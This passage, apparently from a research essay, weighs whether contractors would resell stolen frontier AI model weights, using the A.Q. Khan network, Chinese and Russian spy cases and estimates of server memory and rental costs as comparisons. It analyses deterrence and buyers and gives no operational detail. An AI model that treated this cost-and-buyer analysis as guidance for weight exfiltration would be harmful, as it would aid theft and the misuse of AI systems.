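| Customer | Main deliveries | Reported payment |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Drawings and sample machines from about 1987; used machines and newer drawings in the mid-1990s | About $3 million for one shipment; earlier sums disputed |
| North Korea | About two dozen machines, mostly in the late 1990s | Possibly missile technology; alleged bribes to two generals |
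| Libya | Drawings and parts in 1991; machines, parts, uranium gas and a bomb design from 1997 to 2003 | $100 million or $200 million |

The $3 million figure comes from B. S. A. Tahir, Khan's chief associate in Dubai. According to the Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004), Tahir said the Iranians paid it in cash for two containers of used centrifuges. In a study of Khan's exports that the US Department of Defense has put online, Bruno Tertrais counts 500 used machines among the deliveries of those years. If these were the same goods, Iran paid about $6,000 each for machines that Pakistan no longer wanted.

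Laufer notes that reports of the price of Khan's 1987 offer to Iran range from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Mirza Aslam Beg, who was Pakistan's army chief under Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto, claimed she had told him Iran was offering $4 billion. His account is second-hand, and nobody has produced evidence of a payment close to that size.

The usual figure for what Khan charged Libya is $100 million. George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, wrote in his memoirs that the agency believed this figure. When the Americans mentioned it to the Libyans, the Libyans answered, "A hundred million? We thought the price was $200 million!" (RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023) retells the story.) Perhaps the CIA had missed some payments, or the Libyans were counting goods they had ordered but not yet paid for. Libya later gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear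 inspectors, details of its payments, but the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) doesn't include a total.

Neither figure is Khan's profit, because about 50 people worked actively in the network and it had to buy or make most of what it sold to Libya. One order from a Malaysian factory cost $3.4 million, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pakistan Network* (2005). Laufer gives $13 million for that order, but the Malaysian police put it at 13 million ringgit, so he probably mistook the currency. How much Khan himself kept isn't publicly known.

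### What the money bought

Libya's first purchase suggests that drawings alone weren't worth much to a customer with little industry. Libya turned Khan down in 1984 because it lacked the people and resources to use his technology. In 1991 it bought some design documents and components, and its officials felt they had paid too much. A United Nations embargo then interrupted the deal, and much of the equipment Libya had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai. Iranian scientists told the IAEA that they had received some of this equipment.

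The later deal, with Libya, was far more ambitious. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) describes how Khan's network undertook to supply a complete plant, with continuing technical help. Libya ordered 10,000 of the newer centrifuges. Each had roughly 100 parts, so the network had to find about a million parts. It also sold Libya a workshop for making its own parts. One of Khan's associates allegedly sent seven or eight Libyan technicians to Spain twice to learn to use one of the machine tools. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that Khan's laboratory reportedly offered customers help around the clock and printed colour brochures.

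Selling all this together also protected Khan's price. In Ali and colleagues' model, the price of information collapses because every buyer can resell it. Libya could have copied Khan's drawings for another country, but it could hardly have supplied a million parts, or engineers who had built a working plant. It couldn't even finish its own machines without him, because the rotating parts never arrived.

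A contractor with model weights has much less to add to the file. He could help the buyer set up the model, but a government able to run one will usually have engineers who can do this. The best extra he could offer is probably the next model, if a patron still employs him to steal it. That would give him a reason to keep his job and hide the first sale. Khan's job was similarly useful, since it gave him the machines, the suppliers and an excuse to travel.

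The network's service was often poor. One of the two newer machines that Libya received as samples lacked the protective coating needed for use with uranium gas. A German supplier allegedly failed to deliver pipes that Libya had already paid for, and RUSI reports that some goods were so bad that Khan had to replace them. Libya kept buying anyway, presumably because it had no other supplier. A buyer of stolen weights might also tolerate poor service if no published model were nearly as capable, but it would have less need to, since a complete file either runs or doesn't.

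### States that did not buy

| State | Approach | Reported response |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | October 1990, through a middleman | Feared a sting, but wanted a sample |
| Syria | A letter in 2001, and possibly a meeting in the 1990s | Refusal, according to President Bashar al-Assad |
| Egypt | Date unknown | Refusal |

The Iraqi offer is the best documented, because United Nations inspectors found papers about it in 1995. The middleman, who said he represented Khan, offered a bomb design and help with enriching uranium. Iraq's weapons scientists suspected a trap but advised asking for a sample. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Khan's Bomb Offer to Saddam's Iraq* (2010) concludes from one of the documents that the scientists took the offer seriously. Former leaders of the programme told inspectors that no sample came. War began about three months after the offer. Khan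 and the Pakistani government denied making the offer.

Assad gave a similar reason for refusing. According to Ynetnews, he told an Austrian newspaper that he didn't know whether the letter was genuine or an Israeli forgery meant to trap Syria. He had an interest in denying any deal, since Israel had recently bombed a suspected nuclear site in his country. Some intelligence sources believe Syria did buy centrifuges.

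Khan had built Pakistan's enrichment plant, which gave him better credentials than almost any other illicit seller. If governments suspected even him of being bait, they would be more suspicious of an anonymous hacker offering a frontier model. The chance of payment in the first section's formula should reflect this suspicion. A contractor might be refused by three governments, and people in all three would then know what he is selling.

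### How much did Pakistan know?

Khan confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004 and took sole responsibility. The government agreed with him. Some evidence supports this account. His laboratory had a great deal of independence, and its security officers reported to him. Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission also seems to have had no part in the sales, though a deliberate government export policy would probably have involved it.

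But senior people had many chances to find out. Bhutto said that in 1989 the Iranian leader Hashemi Rafsanjani told her Pakistan's military had offered Iran nuclear technology, and he asked for her approval. She said she refused. In the same year, Pakistan's main intelligence service reported suspicious activities to President Ghulam Ishaq Khan, who only told A. Q. Khan to be careful. A. Q. Khan has said that Beg explicitly authorised the sales to Iran. Beg denies this, although he admits that the two countries discussed nuclear cooperation.

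Tertrais concludes that the exports were "a little bit of both", a private business and a state policy, and that the balance varied by customer. An earlier president had probably approved limited cooperation with Iran, and Khan went further. The military probably knew about the transfers to North Korea, which was supplying Pakistan with missiles. There is little evidence that officials took part in the Libyan deal, which was by far the most lucrative. Tertrais's conclusion seems the most sensible, partly because Khan and the generals each had strong reasons to blame the other.

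Some officers may also have been paid. Khan gave the British journalist Simon Henderson a letter, dated 1998 and apparently from a senior North Korean official, about payments to two Pakistani generals. *For the Love of Money* (Henderson, 2011) puts the total at more than $3 million. The alleged recipients were Jehangir Karamat, a former army chief, and Zulfiqar Khan. The Hindu reported that both men called the letter false.

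Senior American officials and a former IAEA investigator thought the letter fitted what they knew of the trade. Tad Farrell questioned it because the date didn't follow the North Korean calendar, the English was unusually natural, and mentioning bribes in writing would have been reckless (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Did North Korea really bribe Pakistan?*, 2011). The letter is too doubtful to use as evidence of a price, but there is other support for the claim that generals were paid. James Lawler, a former CIA officer who worked against the network, says Khan had generals "on his payroll", but does not think this made the sales official policy (NDTV, *Ex CIA Spy Reveals How Nuclear Scientist Had Pak Generals*).

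If Lawler is right, some of the patron's officials may know about a sale while others don't. An officer who shares in the proceeds has a strong reason not to report the sale. In the first section's example, the sale brings in $1 million on average before punishment, and punishment costs $10 million. At a 15% risk of punishment, the contractor would lose $0.5 million on average. If a complicit officer could reduce the risk to 5%, the contractor would instead gain $0.5 million on average, which the two of them could split. A patron therefore has to watch its hackers' supervisors as well as the hackers.

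### Pardon and house arrest

President Pervez Musharraf pardoned Khan the day after the confession. The pardon was conditional on Khan helping investigators, according to NTI, and he stayed under house arrest until early 2009. Albright and Hinderstein found that Pakistan had detained many other people by 2006 but prosecuted none. Mishra (2006) complained in *Closure of the Pakistan-Based A. Q. Khan Network Case* that Pakistan had declared the matter closed that year. Khan died in 2021. China and Russia have punished some insiders far more harshly for selling secrets.

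Khan's popularity was one reason for this leniency. Most Pakistanis credited him with giving the country the bomb, and he had encouraged them to. Tobey (2017), in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*, writes that even Musharraf was wary of crossing him. Pakistan also still needed Khan because it was buying parts abroad through his contacts. Tertrais thinks this may be why he could keep travelling after Musharraf forced him to retire from the laboratory in 2001. The Libyan business also continued after his removal, and the largest deliveries of parts began in December 2002.

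His knowledge may have protected him even more, because in an open trial he could have named every general who had approved a shipment or taken money. Pakistan let the IAEA send him written questions but not interview him. In 2010, after newspapers had published more of his claims, the government asked a court for permission to investigate him and to stop him talking to the foreign press, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Pakistani Government Seeks to Investigate A.Q. Khan’s Activities* (2010). Khan later said the authorities had forced him to confess.

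A hacking contractor is unlikely to be a national hero, as Khan was, and a patron can replace him more easily. But he would know that a government had ordered the theft of an American company's model, and he might have the messages to prove it. The patron could punish him secretly or pay him to keep quiet, and its choice may depend on whether he has left the messages with someone else.

Pakistan also had less reason to be angry than many patrons would, because none of Khan's three confirmed customers was its main rival, India. Khan told his interrogators that more nuclear states would draw Western attention away from Pakistan. A contractor who sold to a country his patron didn't fear might likewise escape serious punishment, but he would have no such excuse if he sold to his patron's main rival.

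### Seventeen years

About 17 years passed between Khan's first dealings with Iran and his confession. Western agencies had watched him since the 1970s but saw him as a buyer for Pakistan. "We were very slow," Lawler said. By the late 1990s the agencies had signs of sales to Iran and North Korea. Pakistan denied the accusations, and Washington, which had other business with Pakistan, was unwilling or unable to produce enough proof to force the issue.

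The CIA also chose to wait. Tobey quotes Tenet explaining that acting on the first piece of evidence might remove only part of a network and allow it to grow back. By 2003 the agency had people inside Khan's network. StrategyPage's *The Conning Khan Caper Revealed* (2008), which is not a strong source, reports that the CIA paid $10 million to the Tinners, a Swiss family of engineers who had supplied Khan for decades. If four hackers split a $2 million sale of weights equally, each would get $500,000. An intelligence agency could easily offer one of them more than that to inform on the others.

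In February 2003, inspectors visited Iran's enrichment site and recognised a modified Dutch design. In September, Tenet met Musharraf in a New York hotel and showed him Pakistani blueprints that the CIA had taken from Khan. In early October, American, British, German and Italian authorities diverted the ship BBC China to an Italian port and removed thousands of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme in December and began to tell inspectors what it had bought. In a talk published as Carnegie Council's *Shopping for Bombs* (2006), Gordon Corera considers Libya's decision the most important cause of Khan's downfall.

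Khan couldn't have prevented that decision. Libya was trying to improve its relations with the United States and Britain, and it could offer them its supplier's secrets. Any government that buys stolen weights might later reveal the seller's identity for a similar reason.

The long delay would also weaken deterrence, even if punishment were certain eventually. If a seller discounts future losses by 10% a year, a $10 million loss 17 years from now counts as about $2 million today. In the first section's example, this raises the break-even risk from 10% to about 50%. Khan's discount rate is unknown, but someone who has sold safely for ten years probably doesn't expect to be arrested the next year.

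### Files and factories

Designs are as easy to copy as weights, and Khan's network had the same trouble controlling copies that a patron would. Urs Tinner, a member of the Swiss Tinner family, worked at the Malaysian factory that made parts for Libya. He took back each drawing when a part was finished, erased the files from the factory's computers and removed a hard disk when he left. He told the staff he was protecting trade secrets. The IAEA still found that much of the network's sensitive information was in electronic form, and that several members had documents about making nuclear weapons.

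A buyer, however, needs years to put centrifuge designs to use. Libya obtained drawings in 1991 and whole machines in 1997, tested its first machine successfully in 2000, and never enriched any uranium. Iran was a more capable customer, and the designs let it skip many difficult steps. It has since developed at least ten models of its own, but it too needed many years to build its plants.

This delay should reduce what a buyer will pay. Suppose a plant is worth $100 million once it works, takes ten years to build, and has a 5% chance of being stopped in each of those years, which gives it a 60% chance of ever working. If the buyer also discounts future gains by 10% a year, the project is worth only about $23 million at the start, before subtracting construction costs. A government that already had suitable computers could use stolen weights almost at once, so it wouldn't have to discount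 their value for delay, though it would still have to allow for better models coming out.

Building a plant also leaves evidence. The network's suppliers and workshops were spread over 13 countries. IAEA inspectors found particles of enriched uranium on equipment in Libya, and parts that Pakistan later sent them for comparison supported Libya's claim that the particles had come from abroad. But Malaysian nuclear experts who saw photographs of the seized parts could not say for certain that they belonged to a centrifuge. The searchers in Italy missed a container on the same ship, and that container reached Libya in March 2004.

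Weights could be sold in a single transfer, with no factories or freighters for anyone to watch. The patron might not learn of the sale until the buyer had been using the model for months, and seizing a later shipment wouldn't help.

Albright and Hinderstein feared in 2006 that copies of Khan's files could form the core of a new network. By 2023, according to RUSI, no network quite like his had appeared. The copies may still exist, but whoever has them would also need parts, money and people who know how to build a plant. Stolen model weights are much closer to a finished product than centrifuge designs are.

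## How China and Russia have punished insiders who sold secrets

China and Russia both use private hackers, and both have punished some sellers of secrets far more harshly than Pakistan punished Khan, who spent about five years under house arrest. Most of these sellers worked for the state or for institutes that held its secrets. Neither country is publicly known to have punished a contractor for reselling something it hired him to steal, so a contractor would have to guess from these cases what would happen to him.

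### Liu's copies

On 19 March 2025 China's Ministry of State Security publicised the death sentence of an engineer surnamed Liu, whose conduct was close to what a patron would fear from a contractor. According to Global Times' *Researcher sentenced to death for selling state secrets after resignation* (2025), Liu was an assistant engineer at a research institute and resented being passed over for promotion. Before resigning he secretly copied a large amount of classified material to use for revenge and blackmail. He later joined an investment firm and fell into debt speculating in shares with borrowed money. He then offered the material to a foreign intelligence service.

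The foreign intelligence service got the files for very little and broke off contact. Within months Liu was looking for another buyer, and he travelled through several countries over half a year, according to The Star's *China says ex-engineer to be executed for spying* (2025). It is unclear whether anyone else bought the files. Both reports rest on a single post by the ministry, which did not name the institute or the foreign service. The low price is the most doubtful detail, because the ministry would like potential sellers to believe that foreign spies will cheat them. It is still plausible, since an unknown seller with urgent debts has little bargaining power.

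If the account is right, Liu kept his copies in case he needed them and used them when his circumstances changed. A contractor who parts with a patron on bad terms could do the same, perhaps long afterwards, when he runs out of money.

The ministry also said its officers had closely monitored Liu's communications with foreign services. They probably noticed him late, since watching him from the start would have meant letting him carry secrets through several countries. The ministry probably wanted to appear more vigilant than it was.

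### Huang Yu and his relatives

Huang Yu, a computer technician at an encryption institute in Sichuan, sold secrets for about nine years. Angry at losing his post, he sent some military codes to a foreign spy agency, which checked that they were genuine and then recruited him, according to South China Morning Post's *China reveals it executed scientist for spying in 2016*. *Man sentenced to death for leaking State secrets* (Ma, 2016) reported a first payment of $10,000, a promised $5,000 a month and total earnings of more than $700,000. The first payment and nine years at the monthly rate come to $550,000. The remaining $150,000 or so probably included the extra money he got for documents that his wife copied at work.

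Huang's buyer kept paying him because he kept bringing new material. Liu had only what he had copied before he left, and a contractor with one set of weights would likewise have no new material to offer.

When Huang began to run out of documents, he turned to his wife and brother-in-law, who both worked with state secrets. His frequent travel and unexplained wealth gave him away, according to Shine's *Death sentence over selling of state secrets*, and the authorities detained him in 2011. His wife got five years in prison and his brother-in-law three, both for negligence. The authorities also punished 29 former colleagues. A patron that punished a hacking firm's employees this way would give them good reason to watch one another. But an employee who discovered a colleague's sale too late to prevent it might keep quiet to avoid being punished too.

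### Other sentences in China

Courts have not sentenced every such seller to death. The Independent called a death sentence that the ministry announced in November 2024 "rare". Courts have since imposed others, the latest of which AP reported on 23 November in *China sentences an official to death for spying and leaking national secrets* (2026).

The sentences in publicised cases vary widely.

| Seller | Goods | Reported pay | Sentence |
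|---|---|---|---|
| Huang Yu | Over 150,000 items, 90 of them top secret | Over $700,000 | Death, carried out in 2016 |
| Liu | Large amount of classified files | Very little | Death |
| Official in the November 2026 case | 35 state secrets | About $150,000 | Death |
| Former ministry official surnamed Zhang | Not public | Not public | Death with a two-year reprieve |
| Business executive surnamed Shen | Confidential terms of a nuclear power tender | Not reported | 17 years |
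| Man surnamed Tang | Military secrets | About $31,000 | 15 years |

Zhang's case comes from Nessuno tocchi Caino's *China* (2025). Courts usually commute a reprieved death sentence to prison. Liu reportedly earned very little and was still sentenced to death, so a contractor who sold weights to a foreign service could not count on a lighter sentence because he was paid little.

Selling the weights could count as espionage even if they were not a Chinese state secret. Article 4 of China's Counter-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023 (全国人民代表大会常务委员会, *中华人民共和国反间谍法*), covers illegally giving foreign organisations or individuals state secrets or other data that bears on national security and interests. A model stolen from an American company on the state's orders could plausibly count as such data, even if the buyer were a foreign company rather than a spy agency.

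The official in the November 2026 case had already disclosed some information when a foreign intelligence officer threatened to report him to the Chinese authorities unless he cooperated. A government that bought weights could blackmail a contractor in the same way, perhaps to get the next model without paying. The Straits Times' *China sentences official to death for spying for foreign power* (2026) adds that the official lost all his personal property.

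### Mikhailov and Stoyanov

Russia's best-known case is less clear, because the trial was secret and the motive is disputed. In February 2019 a Moscow military court convicted Sergei Mikhailov and Ruslan Stoyanov of treason and sentenced them to 22 and 14 years in prison, respectively, according to Reuters' *Russia Sentences Cyber Experts to Long Jail Terms for Treason* (2019). Mikhailov had been a senior cybercrime officer in the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and Stoyanov had led Kaspersky's investigations of computer incidents. Georgy Fomchenkov, an internet entrepreneur, pleaded guilty and got seven years, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Cyber Expert Sentenced for Treason in FSB Scandal* (2019).

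Meduza's *Sources tell Russian newspaper that FSB agents leaked secret data* (2018) summarises a report in the newspaper Kommersant, whose sources said the men had passed files to the FBI from a criminal case against Pavel Vrublevsky, the former head of a payments company. The alleged price was $10 million. The men supposedly sent the files on a compact disc through Kimberly Zenz, an analyst at the American company Verisign. Zenz denied this, and Verisign denied receiving secret information, according to Fortune (2017).

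The charges left out the money because investigators could not verify the amount. Meduza's *Russian military court sentences two former cybersecurity officials* (2019) reports fines of about $6,100 for Mikhailov and $2,300 for Stoyanov, which would be oddly small if the court believed they had collected millions. The $10 million figure is too doubtful to use as a price for secrets.

Brian Krebs, an American cybercrime journalist, wrote in KrebsOnSecurity that Vrublevsky's grudge is the most likely explanation. Vrublevsky had accused the two men since 2010, and a court convicted him in 2013 of hiring someone to attack a competitor's website. Krebs is not neutral, since he received files taken from Vrublevsky's company and wrote a book about him. Two of the accused reportedly said they had shared information only informally, to help catch criminals Russia could not reach.

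Other accounts connect the arrests to the 2016 hack of the US Democratic Party. Sources told the Russian outlet The Bell that Mikhailov's team had told the Americans about the role of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and that the GRU had ordered the arrests during a fight over funding. The Moscow Times' *Russian Media Outlet Links Treason Case Against Top Cyber-Crime Fighters* (2017) describes The Bell's investigation.

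The timing makes a political explanation more likely. Vrublevsky had made his accusations six years before the arrests in December 2016, which came shortly after the US government accused Russia of interfering in its election. Researchers told Reuters they took the arrests as a signal that Russia would no longer tolerate some forms of cooperation. If they were right, a contractor could still be punished for a sale that his patron has overlooked for years.

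### Selling that carries on

Insiders at Chinese police bureaus, banks and telephone companies sell citizens' personal data through Telegram, a messaging service that China blocks. Two researchers from the security company SpyCloud said in CyberWire's *The hidden cost of data hoarding* (2025) that they followed hundreds of Chinese-language channels, some with tens of thousands of accounts. A basic search on a person is free or costs about a dollar. More expensive searches, which an insider runs at work, can return phone records or locations.

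Recruiters tell insiders they can earn up to 10,000 yuan, or about $1,400, in a day. At that rate, an insider would make about $340,000 in 250 days, more than four times Huang's average yearly income from spying. Brokers probably exaggerate in their advertisements because they want recruits, and they also promise that the risk of being caught is small. SpyCloud found one advertisement that listed police and public bank employees among the broker's most profitable partners.

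Chinese authorities may not tolerate this trade. Recorded Future (2021) described low official tolerance of cybercrime and frequent crackdowns on Chinese-language markets. The trade may survive because there are too many sellers to catch. Some channels refuse to sell data on officials or employees of state companies, which suggests their owners worry about whom they might anger. Others sell data on party members, soldiers and even the state's own hackers.

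Files from hacking contractors are on sale too. SpyCloud's *State Secrets for Sale* describes a May 2025 offer of documents from VenusTech, a large Chinese security company. A sample appeared to show the company charging a customer 65,000 yuan (about $9,000) a month for regular data from the South Korean parliament's email server. It is unclear whether employees or outside hackers took the files, so they are weak evidence of disloyalty. In August 2026, according to KELA, someone offered an archive supposedly from another contractor, Integrity Technology Group.

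DFRLab's *Take the Bribe but Watch Your Back* (2024) describes an unwritten deal in which Russia tolerates criminal hackers as long as they mainly attack foreigners, avoid harming the Kremlin's foreign policy and help the state when it asks. The Washington Times (2017) reported that Stoyanov described a similar deal in a letter from prison.

### Buyers, embarrassment and protectors

The severity of the punishment seems to depend most on the kind of buyer. All the death sentences described here involved a foreign intelligence service, while the data brokers sell mostly to fraudsters, marketers and curious people. But the ministry chooses which cases to publicise, and it wants to warn people about foreign spies, so the difference may be smaller than it looks. An insider also can't know who will end up with the data he sells. One of the SpyCloud researchers pointed out that Western analysts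 can use such data to track Chinese state hackers.

If the political account of Mikhailov's arrest is right, embarrassment can matter as much as what was sold. Reselling frontier weights could badly embarrass the contractor's patron, because a buyer caught with the model might reveal which government ordered the theft.

Some sellers have protectors who shield them from prosecution. Maksim Yakubets, who leads the Russian criminal group Evil Corp, married the daughter of an influential former FSB official, and her father shielded him. But this protection can fail. Grigory Tsaregorodtsev, an FSB officer in Perm, discovered in 2016 that a group was selling stolen American card data, and took about $1.7 million to leave it alone. In 2022 the interior ministry's police arrested six of the group's members, who then informed on him. Tsaregorodtsev got nine years in prison and a fine of about $3.5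 million. His lawyers argued that he had committed fraud, not bribery, because he had never provided the protection.

DFRLab suggests that the FSB abandoned him partly because other hackers would stop paying for protection if an officer could take their money and do nothing. He was also a minor figure with no known part in any operation that mattered to Moscow. A contractor who had stolen a frontier model would matter more to his patron. But an official who overlooks sales of card data might not overlook a sale to a foreign government, because he could be charged with treason himself.

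### Severe, but how likely?

Publicised punishments show how severely a state can punish a seller but not how often it catches one. Suppose China catches and publicises two sellers a year. That is half of all sellers if four people sold secrets that year, but only 1% if 200 did. Nobody outside the government knows which is closer to the truth. The number of punishments is also uncertain, because AP notes that Chinese courts rarely publish such cases, and the state waited until 2024 to reveal that it had executed Huang in 2016.

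The first section's formula still works for a death sentence if execution is given a dollar value. A contractor who wanted $10,000 to accept an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of execution would be valuing it as a loss of $10 million. If he stood to gain $1 million from a sale, his break-even risk would be 10%. If he wanted $50,000, the loss would be $50 million and the break-even risk 2%. These limits are generous, because few people would accept a 10% chance of execution for $1 million, whatever amount they would accept for a tiny chance.

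Even the heaviest penalty may not deter a contractor who thinks his patron will never find out. Liu presumably knew that China executes spies. Nagin's finding that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment supports this, though it comes from ordinary crime. This may be why the ministry stresses its surveillance as well as the sentence.

### Why a patron might say nothing

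China could publicise Liu's case with little downside because the secrets were its own. If a patron announced that it had punished a contractor for reselling an American company's model, it would be admitting that it had ordered the theft.

Russia seems to have faced this problem twice. According to The Bell's sources, prosecutors charged Mikhailov's group over the old Vrublevsky files because a trial over the election hack, even behind closed doors, would have amounted to a confession. In 2022 Russia imprisoned 21 members of a hacking group called Lurk. One member had published material suggesting that the FSB had recruited the group to break into the Democratic Party's systems. The authorities never mentioned the FSB, and DFRLab thinks this was because they did not want to make the claim more believable.

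A patron can punish a contractor for reselling by charging him with something else, such as tax evasion or an unrelated hack, by trying him in secret, or by no longer protecting him. Outsiders would not recognise any of these as punishment for a resale, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that patrons leave resellers unpunished.

A secret punishment doesn't deter other contractors, because they never hear about it. Suppose a patron uses 20 firms, each with a 5% chance of reselling something important in the next year, and each resale would cost the patron $10 million. If a public punishment halved that chance, it would prevent half a resale on average, saving the patron $5 million. The patron should stay silent if it expects confirming the theft to cost more than that in sanctions or retaliation, as it easily could for a frontier model.

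A patron may also choose not to punish a contractor for fear of exposing the original theft. If a contractor would lose $50 million if punished, and faces a 20% chance of discovery and then a 10% chance of punishment, his expected loss is $1 million, the same amount he stands to gain in the first section's example. If the chance of punishment after discovery is 50%, his expected loss rises to $5 million. A patron could privately tell its contractors about earlier punishments to convince them that it is likely to punish them too, but everyone it told could later confirm the original theft.

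## Who could run stolen weights and what they can already get

A contractor willing to risk his patron's anger still needs a customer who can run the model and has no cheaper way to get something nearly as good. The largest open-weight models of late 2026 are the best guide to what it takes to run a frontier model, because their developers publish the models' sizes, while most developers who keep their weights private do not.

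### How much memory a model needs

Engineers call each learned number in a model a parameter. A large model runs at a useful speed only if its parameters fit into the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI calculations. The memory needed, in bytes, is

parameters × bits per parameter / 8,

since a byte has eight bits. Using fewer bits for each number makes the model smaller and usually slightly worse. A trillion parameters need 1 terabyte at 8 bits and 500 gigabytes at 4 bits.

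*Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French company Mistral published a model of that size in October. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, it should need 1.4 terabytes, but the actual file is 1.56 terabytes, according to a guide by the chipmaker AMD (2026), because Moonshot kept some of the parameters at 16 bits and the 4-bit ones need extra scaling factors.

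K3 uses only some of its parameters for each token. Almost every layer contains 896 small networks called experts, and each token passes through only 16 of them plus a few shared parts. About 104 billion parameters are active at a time, according to Moonshot's description in Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*. This saves a lot of computation but no memory, because the next token may use different experts.

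AMD ran K3 on a single server with eight of its newest accelerators. The weights took up about two thirds of the memory, and AMD calculated that a conversation of a million tokens would bring the total to 71%. Yotta Labs (2026), a cloud computing company, says K3 realistically needs more than one server. But its example has eight accelerators with 192 gigabytes each, or 1.54 terabytes in all, which is slightly less than the size of the weights file. AMD's accelerators each have 50% more memory than those.

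The table assumes servers with eight accelerators with 288 gigabytes of memory each, or 2.3 terabytes per server. The last model is imaginary, and its size is not an estimate for any real model.

| Model | Parameters | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 1 TB, one server | 0.5 TB, one server |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2.8 TB, two servers | 1.4 TB, one server |
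| Imaginary closed model | 10 trillion | 10 TB, five servers | 5 TB, three servers |

A closed model could be harder to run than an open one of the same size. AMD published software and settings for K3 as soon as the weights came out. A buyer of stolen weights would have no such help, and the buyer's engineers might have to work out how the weights fit together unless the contractor had also stolen the developer's code. Moonshot trained K3 to work well at 4 bits, whereas a closed model may lose more quality if a buyer has to shrink it after training.

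### What it costs to run one copy

Nvidia's B300 accelerator also has 288 gigabytes of memory. In late November it rented for $10.85 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Renting eight would cost about $87 an hour, $2,100 a day or $760,000 a year. Renting enough of them to run the imaginary model would cost $2.3 million a year at 4 bits and $3.8 million at 8 bits.

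Much cheaper offers exist. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* has listed the B300 from $3.51 an hour, which would lower the annual cost of eight to about $250,000. The cheapest offers may be for single chips or for machines that the owner can take back at any time, so a buyer could not count on getting eight linked chips at that price. A buyer could also rent older chips such as the H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 24 of them have enough for K3. The 24 chips would cost $66 an hour at the $2.74 per chip that EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives for actual transactions in October.

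Purchase prices are less certain because manufacturers rarely publish them. H100s cost something like $25,000 to $40,000 each, so 24 would cost $600,000 to $960,000. A new server with eight B300s probably costs at least half a million dollars. At November's rent, a server bought for that much would pay for itself in about eight months, before electricity and staff costs.

These are the costs of running one copy for a few people. Serving the public costs far more because each conversation needs its own memory. By AMD's figures, one server can hold K3 and about seven conversations of a million tokens, or about 370 of 16,000 tokens, before overheads. Ten thousand simultaneous users with 16,000-token conversations would therefore need about 27 servers, which would cost about $21 million a year to rent. Even that may be too few, since AMD makes no claims about speed. This supports Banerjee's doubt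 that thieves could profit by renting out a stolen model, but a government department using the model for its own staff would need only one or a few servers.

Training a model costs much more than running a single copy. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral used 4,000 accelerators for about two months. That is nearly 6 million accelerator-hours, or about $55 million at the November rental price of Nvidia's comparable B200, excluding failed experiments and salaries.

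### Possible buyers

The cost of hardware would stop few buyers who could afford the weights. Someone who can pay $2 million for the file, the price in the first section's example, can probably find another $760,000 a year to run it, but may not want it.

| Buyer | Ability to run the model | Reason to want it | Reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with AI laboratories | Has data centres and specialists | To overtake a rival or learn its methods | Has good models and hackers of its own |
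| State without them | Can rent or buy servers, but may lack engineers | To stop depending on foreign providers | Can use free models; fears American retaliation |
| AI company | Has data centres and specialists | To catch up with competitors | Fears lawsuits and employees who talk |
| Organised criminals | Can rent servers or hijack them | To do work that providers block | Can buy stolen accounts cheaply |
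| Small group | Can rent a server for a few days | To carry out one harmful project | Can't afford the weights; fears a police trap |

States with AI laboratories would gain the most from a stolen frontier model, but there are few of them, and the contractor probably works for one of them. If he works for China, most of the others are American allies. They would risk a serious dispute with the United States by buying an American company's model from a Chinese hacker, and might report him instead.

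Most states have no AI laboratory. A government without one may worry that an American provider could read its questions or cut off its access. Running a model on its own servers would remove both risks, and it can download an open-weight model for free. It needs stolen weights only if the free models aren't good enough.

An AI company has the staff to use the weights fully, including by training its own models on the stolen model's outputs. But dozens of employees might have to know about the purchase, and any of them could go to the police or to a competitor. Companies in other industries have almost no reason to buy the weights, because they can legally pay for access to the same model.

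A small group could afford about $15,000 for a week's rent but not $2 million for the weights. It becomes a realistic customer only if the price collapses or somebody publishes them.

### Free models a few months behind

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) compared open-weight and closed models for the American research group Epoch AI, using an index that combines many tests. From January 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed models. That is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag had been about three months in October 2025.

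The gap varies over time and between tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at 5 points on the same index on 1 September and said it resets with every round of releases. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 scored 88.3 on programming tasks, against 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On very hard academic questions, without tools, it scored about ten points less than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged K3 and another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, capable of many of the coding and office tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

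Open-weight models lag further behind in hacking, a skill that matters to several of the possible buyers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July that the best open-weight model trailed by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in its earlier tests. An October comparison listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at 6 to 7 months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, called GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

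Free models can already do a lot of harm. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A gang that can do this may not need a stolen model.

The lag also allows a rough estimate of how fast stolen weights lose value. Suppose a model has a lead of L months over the free ones when its developer releases it, and the advantage shrinks steadily to zero over that time. A buyer who gets the weights t months after release receives this share of the total benefit:

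(1 − t/L)².

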